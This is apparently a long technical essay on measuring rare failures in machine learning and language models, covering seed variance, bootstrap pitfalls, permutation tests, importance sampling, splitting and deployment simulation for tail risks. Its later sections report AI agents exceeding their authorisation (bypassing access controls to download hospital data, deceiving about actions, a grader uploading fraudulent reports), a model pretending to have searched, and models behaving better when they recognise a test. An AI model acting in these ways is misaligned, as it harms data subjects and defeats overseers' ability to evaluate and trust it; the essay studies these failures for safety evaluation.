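Close agreement between a few seeds doesn't rule out a rare failure. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports on agents with 35 billion parameters that learned to do machine-learning development work. Three seeds of one training method succeeded on 46.8%, 48.0% and 48.8% of tasks, and three seeds of another on 68.0%, 68.8% and 69.2%. The gap between the methods is about twenty times the spread between seeds, which is good evidence that the second method is usually better. But if either method collapsed in one run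 in ten, there would still be a 73% chance of seeing no collapse in three seeds.

Even a difference in averages can take many seeds to establish if the spread is larger. The standard formula for the number of runs per method is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the true difference between the methods and σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At the spread measured in *What Broke & Why*, a researcher needs 16 seeds per method to detect a gain of 5 points and about 100 to detect a gain of 2. These numbers imply a σ of about 5 points. The guide warns against using the wobble between checkpoints of one run as σ, because that wobble doesn't show how much separate runs differ.

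*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes further training of a 35-billion-parameter language model to reason in Greek. One extra training run overturned five conclusions that the researchers had already written down. Three runs of the same recipe differed by up to 7.7 points in accuracy, more than the effect of any change the researchers had tested. All three models always reasoned in Greek and at about the same length, so a recipe can be reproducible on one measure and not on another.

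The benefit of extra seeds shrinks quickly when estimating an average. According to *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% interval around the mean final score extends about 90% of the mean in each direction with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. The paper concludes that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks. But they remain useful for bounding the rate of rare failures. If no run fails, going from five runs to twenty lowers the highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence from 45% to 14%.

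### The minimum over seeds

The minimum over seeds, like the minimum over evaluations, tends to fall as more are added. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of ten 1.54, and the lowest of a hundred 2.51. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained image classifiers with 500 seeds, and the worst scored 2.8 standard deviations below the mean. With 10,000 seeds and shorter training, the worst scored 4.4 standard deviations below. Picard recommends reporting the minimum and maximum along with the mean and standard deviation, which is useful as long as readers also know the number of seeds.

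The effect is large in Tetteh and Fleming's (2026) study of simulated driving, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*. They count an episode as a catastrophe if its safety cost, which comes mainly from collisions, is more than four times the allowed limit. In their hardest setting, the catastrophe rate ranged from 14% to 60% across ten seeds of a standard method and from 6% to 40% across ten seeds of a new one. The table shows the worst rate a researcher would find, on average, after training only some of those seeds.

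| Seeds chosen from the ten | Worst catastrophe rate, standard method | Worst catastrophe rate, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 28% |
| 5 | 50% | 32% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% |

With equal numbers of seeds, the new method's worst run is better by 16 to 20 points. But someone who compared three seeds of the standard method with ten of the new one would find worst runs of about 43% and 40%, respectively, and might think the methods were equally risky.

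The table's calculation can also correct for unequal numbers of seeds. If one method has ten seeds and another has three, a researcher can average the worst result over every possible set of three from the ten, then compare that average with the other method's worst result. The comparison is then fair but still imprecise, because the standard method's 60% comes from a single run, and no other seed was above 44%.

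The minimum over a few seeds also gives limited assurance about future runs. If runs are independent and ties are negligible, a new run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it does worse than all n earlier runs is 1/(n + 1), or one in four for three seeds. The zero-failure bound applies here too, with "failure" meaning a score below the observed minimum. After three runs, we can't rule out at 95% confidence that as many as 63% of future runs would score below that minimum.

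Researchers often calculate error bars with the bootstrap. They draw n runs at random from the n they have, allowing repeats, recalculate the statistic, and do this thousands of times. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty. This works well for a mean if there are enough runs, but it fails for a minimum. A resample leaves out the worst run with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, so it returns the observed minimum with probability

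1 − (1 − 1/n)^n

A bootstrap resample of n runs reproduces the observed minimum whenever it includes the worst run. The probability of this is 70% for three runs and 65% for ten, and it approaches 63% as n grows. The other resamples give a higher minimum, and none can give a lower one. The bootstrap interval therefore starts at the observed minimum and extends upward, while the risk we care about is that another seed would score below that minimum.

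Statisticians know that the bootstrap can fail for the maximum of a sample, and *moonboot* (2024), a software package for bootstrap methods, uses this as one of its examples. The package implements a variant that draws only m runs from the n, with m smaller than n. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) cites conditions under which this variant works for a maximum, and Banerjee and Chakrabarty (2025) prove that it works for quantiles under mild assumptions. But these results are for large samples, where m can be large and still be a small share of n, so they are little help to a researcher with five seeds.

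Conditional value at risk across runs has the same weakness when there are few runs. Chan and colleagues include it among their metrics and define it as the average final performance of the worst runs. With five runs, the worst 20% is a single run, so the average is the minimum.

### Tests that treat the run as the unit

A significance test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equivalent. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. The usual tests assume independent observations, but checkpoints, tasks and episodes from the same run are not independent evidence about a training method. Researchers should therefore reduce each run to one result, such as its lowest score or whether it collapsed, before comparing runs.

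In Yardımcı and Çoğurcu's robot study, fixed noise lost 5 of 21 tasks under the pooled definition and the controller lost none. Fisher's exact test takes the total number of failures as given and calculates how often chance would divide them at least this unevenly between the two methods. If we treat the 21 tasks as independent, the test gives p = 0.048, which looks significant. But the seven tasks in a run share one set of parameters, so each method has only three independent observations. Two of the three fixed-noise runs lost a task and none of the controller runs did, which gives p = 0.40.

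With three runs per method, no result could have been significant. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. If all three runs of one method fail and none of the other's do, that split and its reverse are the two most extreme, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. With four runs per method there are 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, and a significant result still requires every run of one method to fail and every run of the other to succeed. With ten runs per method, five failures against none are enough (p = 0.03). In the search-agent experiment described earlier, seven of ten Search-r1 runs and none of the M-ASK runs had collapsed by step 500 (p = 0.003).

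When each run gives a numeric result rather than just a pass or failure, researchers can compare two methods with a permutation test. They calculate the difference between the two groups of runs, shuffle the method labels among the runs, and find how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original. Chan and colleagues apply this test to each algorithm's average rank across tasks. For metrics that describe a single run, such as its drawdown, they shuffle the ranks of the runs. For metrics that describe a group of runs, such as the spread of final scores, they shuffle the runs themselves and recalculate the metric.

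Training separate runs on several tasks makes smaller p-values possible. With three runs per method on each task, one task allows 20 arrangements and two tasks allow 20 × 20 = 400. Chan and colleagues could therefore find significant differences on 60 Atari games with only five runs per game. The seven tasks in the robot study wouldn't have helped in this way, because they all belonged to the same runs. Even a significant difference in average rank doesn't show which algorithm is safer if the dangerous failure was too rare to occur in any run.

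The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance. Five algorithms form ten pairs, and if all five were equivalent and the ten tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The Holm method limits this chance to 5% by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Chan and colleagues prefer the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which limits the expected share of reported differences that are false. Both methods need more runs than uncorrected tests do. On a single task with fewer than six runs per algorithm, no p-value can be low enough to meet Holm's first threshold of 0.005.

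Some researchers pair the runs of two methods by seed and test the differences within pairs. Pairing makes the comparison more precise if a seed affects both methods in the same way, for example by giving them the same starting parameters. Seeds often don't have such a shared effect. Cowling found that no SmolVLA seed was consistently better across different amounts of training data. In Tetteh and Fleming's hardest setting, one seed gave the standard method its best run, with catastrophes in 14% of episodes, and the new method its worst, with 40%. Pairing also reduces the number of possible arrangements of the results, so with three pairs, even a one-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.125.

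Fixing metrics and thresholds in advance matters for significance tests too. Tetteh and Fleming made eight comparisons on a simulated racing task. Six reached the smallest p-value possible for their number of runs when they averaged the last ten rounds of training, but only three did when they used the last round alone. Both choices are reasonable, so a researcher who chose after seeing the results could easily pick the more impressive one without meaning to mislead anyone.

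Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests altogether, because people tend to read a non-significant result as proof that two methods are equal, and because a tiny difference can be significant if there is enough data. They recommend confidence intervals instead, since these show how large the difference might be. However, they found that bootstrap intervals based on only three runs are too narrow.

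### A driving experiment, repeated by accident

Tetteh and Fleming's new method used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description. Their agents received a small bonus when the scene resembled descriptions of safe driving. In the hardest setting, which had the densest traffic and the largest map, the catastrophe rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. With ten seeds per method and 50 test episodes per seed, the bootstrap interval for the reduction was 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points.

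The researchers trained another set of agents to test an adjustment to the bonus, but the adjustment never took effect in this simulator, so they had accidentally repeated the original experiment. The catastrophe rate differed between the two sets by 7.5 points in the easy setting, 6.8 in the medium one and 8.2 in the hard one. On the four seeds that both hard sets shared, the difference was 11.5 points, so using the same seed number did not reproduce the same agent.

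Repeating the same set-up can move the result by 8 points, which makes a claimed gain of 12 points much less impressive. The five repeated runs in the hard setting had a catastrophe rate of 27.6%, only 4 points better than the standard method. Combining all fifteen runs of the new method gives a rate of 22.1% and a gain of 9.5 points.

The gain may still be real despite the repetition. In a permutation test, equivalent sets of runs would differ by 8.2 points or more about 29% of the time, but the new method did better on nine of the ten matched seeds. A test that counts only the winner of each pair gives p = 0.02. One that also uses the size of each difference gives p = 0.07, because the single exception was large. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the direction of the effect is detectable but its size is imprecise, which seems about right for the catastrophe rate. It is less clear whether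 the agents drive better. In 29% of the new method's episodes, the car incurred no cost but earned very little reward, compared with 5% for the standard method, so some of the improvement may come from cars that hardly drove.

In the easy setting, the catastrophe rate *rose* from 14.0% with the standard method to 32.7% with the new one, and the bootstrap interval for the increase, 5.3 to 35.3 points, is too narrow. Each method had three seeds, with rates of 10%, 12% and 20% for the standard method and 20%, 28% and 50% for the new one. A permutation test on these six runs gives p = 0.20, so they don't establish that the new method is worse, even though the bootstrap interval excludes zero.

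The two answers differ because the bootstrap only resamples the existing runs. Every run of the new method had a catastrophe rate at least as high as every run of the standard one, so no resample could put the new method ahead. With three seeds per method, even if the methods were equivalent, all of one method's rates would be higher than all of the other's about 10% of the time.

### Leaving out bad runs on purpose

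Some researchers deliberately use measures that ignore the worst runs. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which is the average of the pooled scores from all runs on all tasks after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports it with the ordinary mean because the interquartile mean is less sensitive to outlying seeds.

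Agarwal and colleagues make a good case for the interquartile mean. A few games with enormous scores can dominate an ordinary mean, while a median doesn't change even if the agent scores zero on nearly half the games. Medians are also imprecise. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, and found that reliable comparisons of medians would take about 50 to 100 runs per game. The interquartile mean was much more precise with the same number of runs. A researcher who can do only five runs and wants to know which algorithm is typically better should probably use it.

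The interquartile mean is a poor measure of safety for the same reason. If two of ten runs on a task score 0 and the other eight score 0.90, the interquartile mean is 0.90, the same as if all ten had scored 0.90. The ordinary mean is 0.72. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which show the share of runs above each score and so make the two failed runs easy to see. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) uses profiles to check whether one method is ahead at every score, which would make it better in the tail as well as in the middle.

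Top-K averages are harder to defend. Kumar and Nagaraj (2022), in *Introspective Experience Replay*, trained five seeds of each method and averaged the best three. They argue that a top-K average gives a more stable comparison because learning curves are so erratic that the agent learns nothing useful in some runs. They also cite several earlier papers that selected the best runs.

Unlike the interquartile mean, this measure discards only bad results, so it favors methods that vary more. For normally distributed scores, the best three of five runs average 0.55 standard deviations above the true mean. If two methods both average 0.80, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.20, their top-3 averages will be about 0.83 and 0.91, and the less reliable method will look much better. The measure can also hide a high failure rate. If 30% of a method's runs fail, there is an 84% chance that no more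 than two of five do, in which case the average excludes every failure.

Whether to leave out bad runs depends on what happens to them in practice. It is sensible to compare typical ability if a researcher wants to know whether an idea can work at all and a failed run wastes only computing time. Someone who always trains five agents and releases the best can reasonably judge a method by its best run, provided they retest that agent on new episodes.

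The best of several seeds, like the best of many checkpoints, may score well partly through luck in the test. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times and divided the test images into two halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, so choosing the best seed would have been almost useless in this experiment. Jordan found larger real differences between seeds when training was unstable or when the test data differed from the training data, which are also the conditions where a developer should worry most about a bad run.

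Bad runs have to stay in the results if nobody can discard them before they cause harm. This applies to an agent that keeps learning while people use it, and to a company that can afford to train only once. It also applies when every customer trains their own copy, since a 5% failure rate would give one customer in twenty a broken agent.

The table lists the least that a researcher should report when comparing worst cases, with the results of an invented experiment as an example.

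| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Number started, and any left out, with reasons | 10 per method, none left out |
| Rules | Metric, failure limit, length of training and test interval, all chosen beforehand | Success below 0.70 in two tests in a row; 1,000 steps, tested every 10 |
| Failed runs | Count, and the highest failure rate not ruled out | Method A: 0 of 10, up to 26%; method B: 5 of 10, up to 78% |
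| Worst run | Lowest score after the skill was learned, with the same number of seeds for each method | A: 0.74; B: 0.31 (10 seeds each) |
| Typical run | Mean or interquartile mean, labelled as such | Interquartile mean: A 0.88; B 0.90 |
| Comparison | Test on whole runs, number of comparisons, and smallest p-value possible | Fisher's exact test, p = 0.03; one comparison; smallest possible 0.00001 |
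| Individual results | One result for every run, so that readers can apply their own measure | List of 20 lowest scores |

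## Estimating failures too rare for an ordinary test

If a language model answers a billion queries a day and one answer in a million goes badly wrong, about 1,000 go wrong every day. Ordinary testing can't rule out a rate that low. The zero-failure bound in the previous section requires about 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out a rate above one in 10,000, and about three million to rule out a rate above one in a million.

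Models that look safe when asked each question once can still fail at such rates. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five language models trained to refuse them. Each model first answered each request once, always picking the most likely next word. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers then randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Llama complied at least once with 74% of the requests and Qwen with 64%.

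That took over three million answers per model for a small set of requests. Three methods can estimate small probabilities with fewer trials, but each requires assumptions that plain counting doesn't.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling draws samples from a source that fails more often than the one under test, then corrects the estimate for the difference. As that source, Angell and colleagues used a copy of each model, altered to comply more readily with harmful requests.

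A language model gives a probability for every possible next word, and multiplying these along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Let p(x) be the probability of answer x under the original model and q(x) its probability under the altered copy. Let h(x) be 1 if a judge, itself a language model, rates the answer harmful, and 0 otherwise. For k answers drawn from the copy,

estimated failure probability = (1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i)

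Suppose the original fails once in 10,000 answers, the copy fails half the time, and the copy is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give any particular harmful answer. Each harmful answer from the copy then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. About 250 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, so the estimate is (250/5,000)/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original's true failure rate. The standard error is 4.5% of the estimate. If we drew 500 answers from the original instead, we would see no failures 95% of the time, and we would need about five million answers for the same precision.

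In practice, the reduction in samples is much smaller, because the ratio p/q varies from answer to answer and a few answers can dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. Their check is weakest at that rate, because they compared their estimates with 10,000 direct samples, which would contain no failure 37% of the time, and they left out the requests for which direct sampling had found none.

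The method assumes that the copy can produce every harmful answer the original can. Suppose the original has two kinds of failure, each with a probability of 0.00005. The copy produces the first kind half the time but the second only once in 100,000 answers. In 99.5% of tests with 500 samples, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is about half the true value. In the remaining tests, a single answer of the second kind has a weight of 5 and pushes the estimate to about 100 times the true value. The estimate is correct on average, but any single test is off by a factor of about two or more.

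The researchers blended some of the original model's word choices into the copy's, so that the copy can write anything the original can, though some outputs may still be extremely unlikely. In its current form, the method also requires access to the model's parameters, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models. So far the researchers have applied it only to single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering.

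### Reaching a rare event in stages

Another way to measure a small probability is to write it as a product of larger ones. If a tenth of all replies pass a first level of severity, a tenth of those pass a second, and a tenth of those pass a third, the probability of passing the third level is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. A tester can measure each 0.1 well with 1,000 samples. The hard part is collecting 1,000 samples that have all passed the previous level.

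Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this with a method called RareTrap. It estimates an exceedance probability, the probability that the severity of an outcome reaches or passes a stated level. Their two measures of severity were the length of a reply and how much it repeats itself. Both kinds of failure waste computing time, and neither is directly dangerous. The procedure for length is:

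1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and record the length of each reply.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest replies. The shortest of these replies sets the first level.
3. Make small random changes to the kept prompts until there are 1,000 again, rejecting any change that takes the reply below the level. A second rule rejects some changes that lead to less likely prompts, so that the 1,000 prompts represent all those that pass the level.
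4. Repeat from step 2 until at least a tenth of the replies reach the target, then multiply the shares.

The table shows the stages for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, with a target of 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Length of reply, in tokens | Share of the current prompts that reach it | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|
| 878 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,719 | 10% | 0.01 |
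| 8,118 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 20,000 | 33.5% | 0.000335 |

This took 3,700 evaluations, with 1,000 in the first stage and 900 in each of the others. Drawing 3,700 prompts directly would have produced just over one such reply on average. If the prompts at each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate. The actual error is larger because the prompts in each later stage descend from the 100 kept at the stage before and resemble them.

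Eshra and colleagues tested ten models with public parameters and two commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In 16 of the 40 tests on the public models, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts triggered the behaviour, so the researchers counted those cases. Phi-4-reasoning, for example, ran past 20,000 tokens on all 200. Their reported minimum of 200 evaluations applies only to behaviour that wasn't rare. The other 24 tests took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations.

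For four combinations of model and behaviour, the researchers repeated the procedure five times and compared the results with direct sampling. The averages all fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. This comparison does not show whether the method is accurate for much smaller probabilities, where nobody has checked it on language models in this way.

Splitting works only if severity rises gradually on the way to the failure. Reply length meets this condition, because a prompt that draws 8,000 tokens is a better starting point than one that draws 800. But if a model deletes a user's files whenever a prompt contains one particular phrase, prompts with half the phrase cause no damage, so the early stages have no basis for choosing which prompts to keep. The small changes made to prompts must also be able to reach every region of prompts that causes failures. If all 100 kept prompts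 cause long replies for the same reason, the prompts derived from them may never reveal another cause.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries in a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a test of a few hundred queries to forecast how bad the worst query among 90,000 will be. The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for. Queries can have very different elicitation probabilities even when every answer in the test looks fine.

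Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n reaches or passes. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, shows that the far tails of many distributions take one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues' forecasts, described in the same paper, assume one of these shapes, the Gumbel, for the score

ψ = −log(−log p)

where p is the elicitation probability. The score that one query in n reaches then rises in a straight line with log n. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

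Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds. If this continues, it will fall to 2.67 for one query in 10,000 (a probability of 0.2%) and 1.78 for one in 100,000 (1.7%). So if the worst query in a test of 1,000 elicits the failure about once in 10,000 tries, we should expect a deployment with 100,000 queries to include one that elicits it about once in 60.

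A deployment can be risky even without any especially bad query. The probability of at least one failure over all queries is

1 − Π(1 − p_i)

where p_i is the elicitation probability of query i. With 100,000 queries that each fail once in 100,000 tries, it is 63%.

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the average error in the base-10 logarithm was 1.7, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of 250.

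The researchers also report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error was calculated from the same forecasts, the other 28% were typically wrong by a factor of more than 3,000. Many of these large errors probably occurred in forecasts of tiny probabilities, because the average difference between the forecast and the true value was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts that are too high are safer, because one that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

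Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling any answers. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled real answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, although the probabilities were also much larger. Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to replace the fixed sentence with a proper estimate for each query.

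Extrapolation assumes that the ten highest scores already lie in the part of the tail where the line is straight, and that the deployment's queries come from the same source as the test's. The largest deployments in these experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test. Nobody has checked whether the line stays straight over a millionfold increase, such as from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones.

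### The inputs behind the number

A model's failure probability depends on the distribution of its inputs. Suppose an assistant fails on 1% of legal questions and never on anything else. If legal questions make up 1% of its queries, it fails once in 10,000 queries. If a law firm adopts it and legal questions rise to 10% of its queries, it fails once in 1,000, although the assistant hasn't changed.

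RareTrap's results depend heavily on this choice. Its prompts are strings of 40 tokens, which it builds from random numbers with the help of a small language model, and nothing in the procedure makes them read like real questions. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B fell into severe repetition on about 6% and 5% of prompts with one helper model, and on 0.6% and 0.09% with another. The two models therefore look about equally reliable with the first helper, but Nemotron's failure rate is about seven times Qwen's with the second. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are for controlled comparison and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

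Just rewording a harmful request can change how likely a model is to comply. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of complying was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewording. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. Even a precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to other wordings of the same request.

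Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) have tried to make the test inputs as realistic as possible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and automated graders label it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in real use. The researchers tested this method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, excluding those that involved business customers, programming agents or attached files.

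The forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Where a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were on average no better than assuming no change from the previous model's rates. The worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and there were 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the technical set-up of the simulation and that of real use. They suspect the main cause was a difference in the system that generated the replies, which they have since corrected.

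The simulation counts failures directly, so it is likely to miss very rare ones. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A check for new kinds of misbehaviour after GPT-5.4's release covered about 700,000 replies and could rule out only kinds that occur in more than 0.003% of replies. This limit is higher than the zero-failure bound because the researchers assumed that their audit would detect a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such behaviours. At a billion replies a day, a behaviour just below the limit would occur about 28,000 times a day.

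Red teamers search for inputs that make a model fail, and they can find failures that a random sample of conversations would almost never contain. But 50 successful attacks in 1,000 attempts don't imply a failure rate of 5% in use, because the attackers chose inputs they thought were likely to work. Jones and colleagues also point out that red teamers can turn up failures too rare to matter and miss others because they searched in the wrong place.

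A test made of hard cases can overestimate or underestimate how often a model fails in real use, as OpenAI's older safety tests show. These tests use real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 produced forbidden hateful content for 5.7% of these prompts, compared with 0.039% of replies in real use. In the category of non-violent wrongdoing, it failed on none of the test prompts but about 0.011% of the time in real use.

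Testers can combine the two approaches if they know how much they have changed the frequency of each kind of input. If 1% of real conversations are about a risky subject and a tester raises their share in the sample to 50%, each failure among them counts as one fiftieth of a failure. This is importance sampling again, applied to inputs instead of answers, and Williams and colleagues propose it as a next step. Red teamers usually can't do the same, because nobody knows how often real users would send the invented prompts.

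### Incidents without a denominator

Developers and researchers have begun to publish lists of cases in which an AI agent acted without its operators' authorisation. OpenAI had disclosed 19 such cases by mid-October 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which covers several sources and models, lists 44 cases.

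Neither count gives a failure rate, because neither comes with an exposure. Nineteen incidents in 10,000 agent tasks would be alarming, while 19 in a billion would mean such behaviour is very rare. If OpenAI's 19 cases were independent and came from ten million tasks, the 95% interval for the rate would be about 1.1 to 3.0 per million. The right exposure isn't obvious either. Dividing by the number of customer queries would be wrong, because some of the cases happened while the company was testing models.

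The number of reported incidents depends on who is looking and what they choose to publish. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, appeared in September 2026 with six reports. A month later, the company's disclosure page listed 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, so the longer list mainly reflects later discovery and disclosure rather than new failures. OpenAI learned of three June incidents only in August or September. Such delays will tend to make recent months look safer than they were, so a chart of incidents by month could show an improvement that didn't happen.

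Proportions calculated from a catalogue of incidents have a similar problem. In 25 of the 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. We can't conclude that 57% of all agent incidents involve both, because an agent that hides its actions well is less likely to be catalogued.

A single incident can still be very informative. It proves that the behaviour is possible, and it may show a developer what to fix.

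### Failures that the test doesn't cover

All of these methods can miss a kind of failure and still give a precise-looking number. In importance sampling, the altered copy may almost never produce the failure, and in splitting, the severity score may not rise on the way to it. For example, in nearly every GPT-5.4 reply that reached RareTrap's length limit, the model had spent all its tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. A tester who measured only the visible reply would have recorded these failures as having zero length and searched elsewhere.

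Extrapolation can miss a failure whose cause is separate from that of ordinary failures. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of not including the phrase. The ten highest scores would then be unaffected by it, so a forecast line fitted to them may describe ordinary failures very well and still fail to predict this one.

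Deployment simulation covers ordinary use better, but only the kinds of use people made of the previous model. If the new model can operate a tool that the old one lacked, the old conversations give it no chance to misuse that tool. The simulation would have caught the calculator habit before GPT-5.1's release. This is encouraging, but the habit was fairly common and is the only example of its kind.

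Most of these tests also depend on an automated judge, and a failure that the judge doesn't recognise counts as a success. When the model took the hospital data, the grader for its research task marked some of the resulting answers correct. In another case Forlini describes, the grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

### When the model behaves differently under test

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or from real users. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Simulated deployment was much closer to real use, with rates within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on this and two other measures of test awareness.

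A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily act on that knowledge. However, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how its work would be checked in 62–76% of transcripts from alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what its developers intend, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The researchers' monitors also flagged such reasoning as having affected its decisions more often in these tests than in simulated deployment.

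Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 tasks in ordinary use but once in 100,000 when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. The measured rate would be 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about two in 100,000. This is about a fiftieth of the rate in ordinary use, and more trials would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

None of the three rare-event methods corrects for a model behaving differently when it recognises a test. Importance sampling reweights its answers to match the original model's behaviour on the test prompt, so if the prompt looks like a test, it accurately estimates only how the model behaves in tests. Splitting has the same problem, and its prompts may also look more artificial at each stage. Extrapolation only predicts how the model would behave over a larger number of tests. A failure found by red teaming is still real evidence, unless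 the model was playing along with what it took for fiction, but finding no failures is weak evidence of safety if the model knew it was being watched.

Developers can avoid the problem by studying real use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find previously unknown misbehaviour from users' responses to it. This method finds a failure only after it has reached a user, and a failure that the user doesn't notice may not affect their response.

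## The argument for judging safety by the tail

Measuring a tail costs far more than measuring a mean, so a developer needs a good reason to do it. The argument for judging an agent's safety by its tail has four premises:

1. Later good performance doesn't make up for some harms.
2. The agent is acting on the world when it fails.
3. An agent's mean performance doesn't determine its tail.
4. Testers can measure the tail well enough to guide decisions.

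If all four premises hold for an agent, decisions to release, restrict or withdraw it should rest on tail metrics, but each premise is true of only some agents.

### Harms that later success doesn't repair

Careful dosing later doesn't undo a fatal overdose, while a good week on a packing line can pay for a bad one.

Someone can accept this and still see no need for tail metrics. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, recommends the option with the highest probability-weighted value. Suppose a death is as bad as ten million spoiled boxes, and a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone each time it packs a box. Its expected harm is equivalent to ten spoiled boxes for every box it packs, so average harm is enough to show that the robot is unsafe.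 On this view, the mistake is to count a death and a spoiled box as one failure each, and averaging works once each harm is weighted by its severity. The weight can rise faster than the number of deaths if large accidents are especially bad.

In practice, the prices are often wrong. The safety score of Rabanser and colleagues is a good test case. A language model reads the record of each task and looks for violations of set rules, such as exposing personal data or charging the wrong amount. Each violation has a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for low, medium or high severity, and a task takes the weight of its worst violation. Then

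safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity, given a violation]

The researchers leave this score out of their overall reliability average because they think safety should be judged by the tail. They write that an agent shouldn't get a high safety score if it behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. But their formula gives that agent 0.99, because the product is the average severity over all tasks. An agent with four mild violations in 100 tasks also gets 0.99.

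| Worst violation in a task | Agent with one severe violation in 100 tasks | Agent with four mild violations in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low severity or worse | 1% of tasks | 4% of tasks |
| Medium severity or worse | 1% | 0% |
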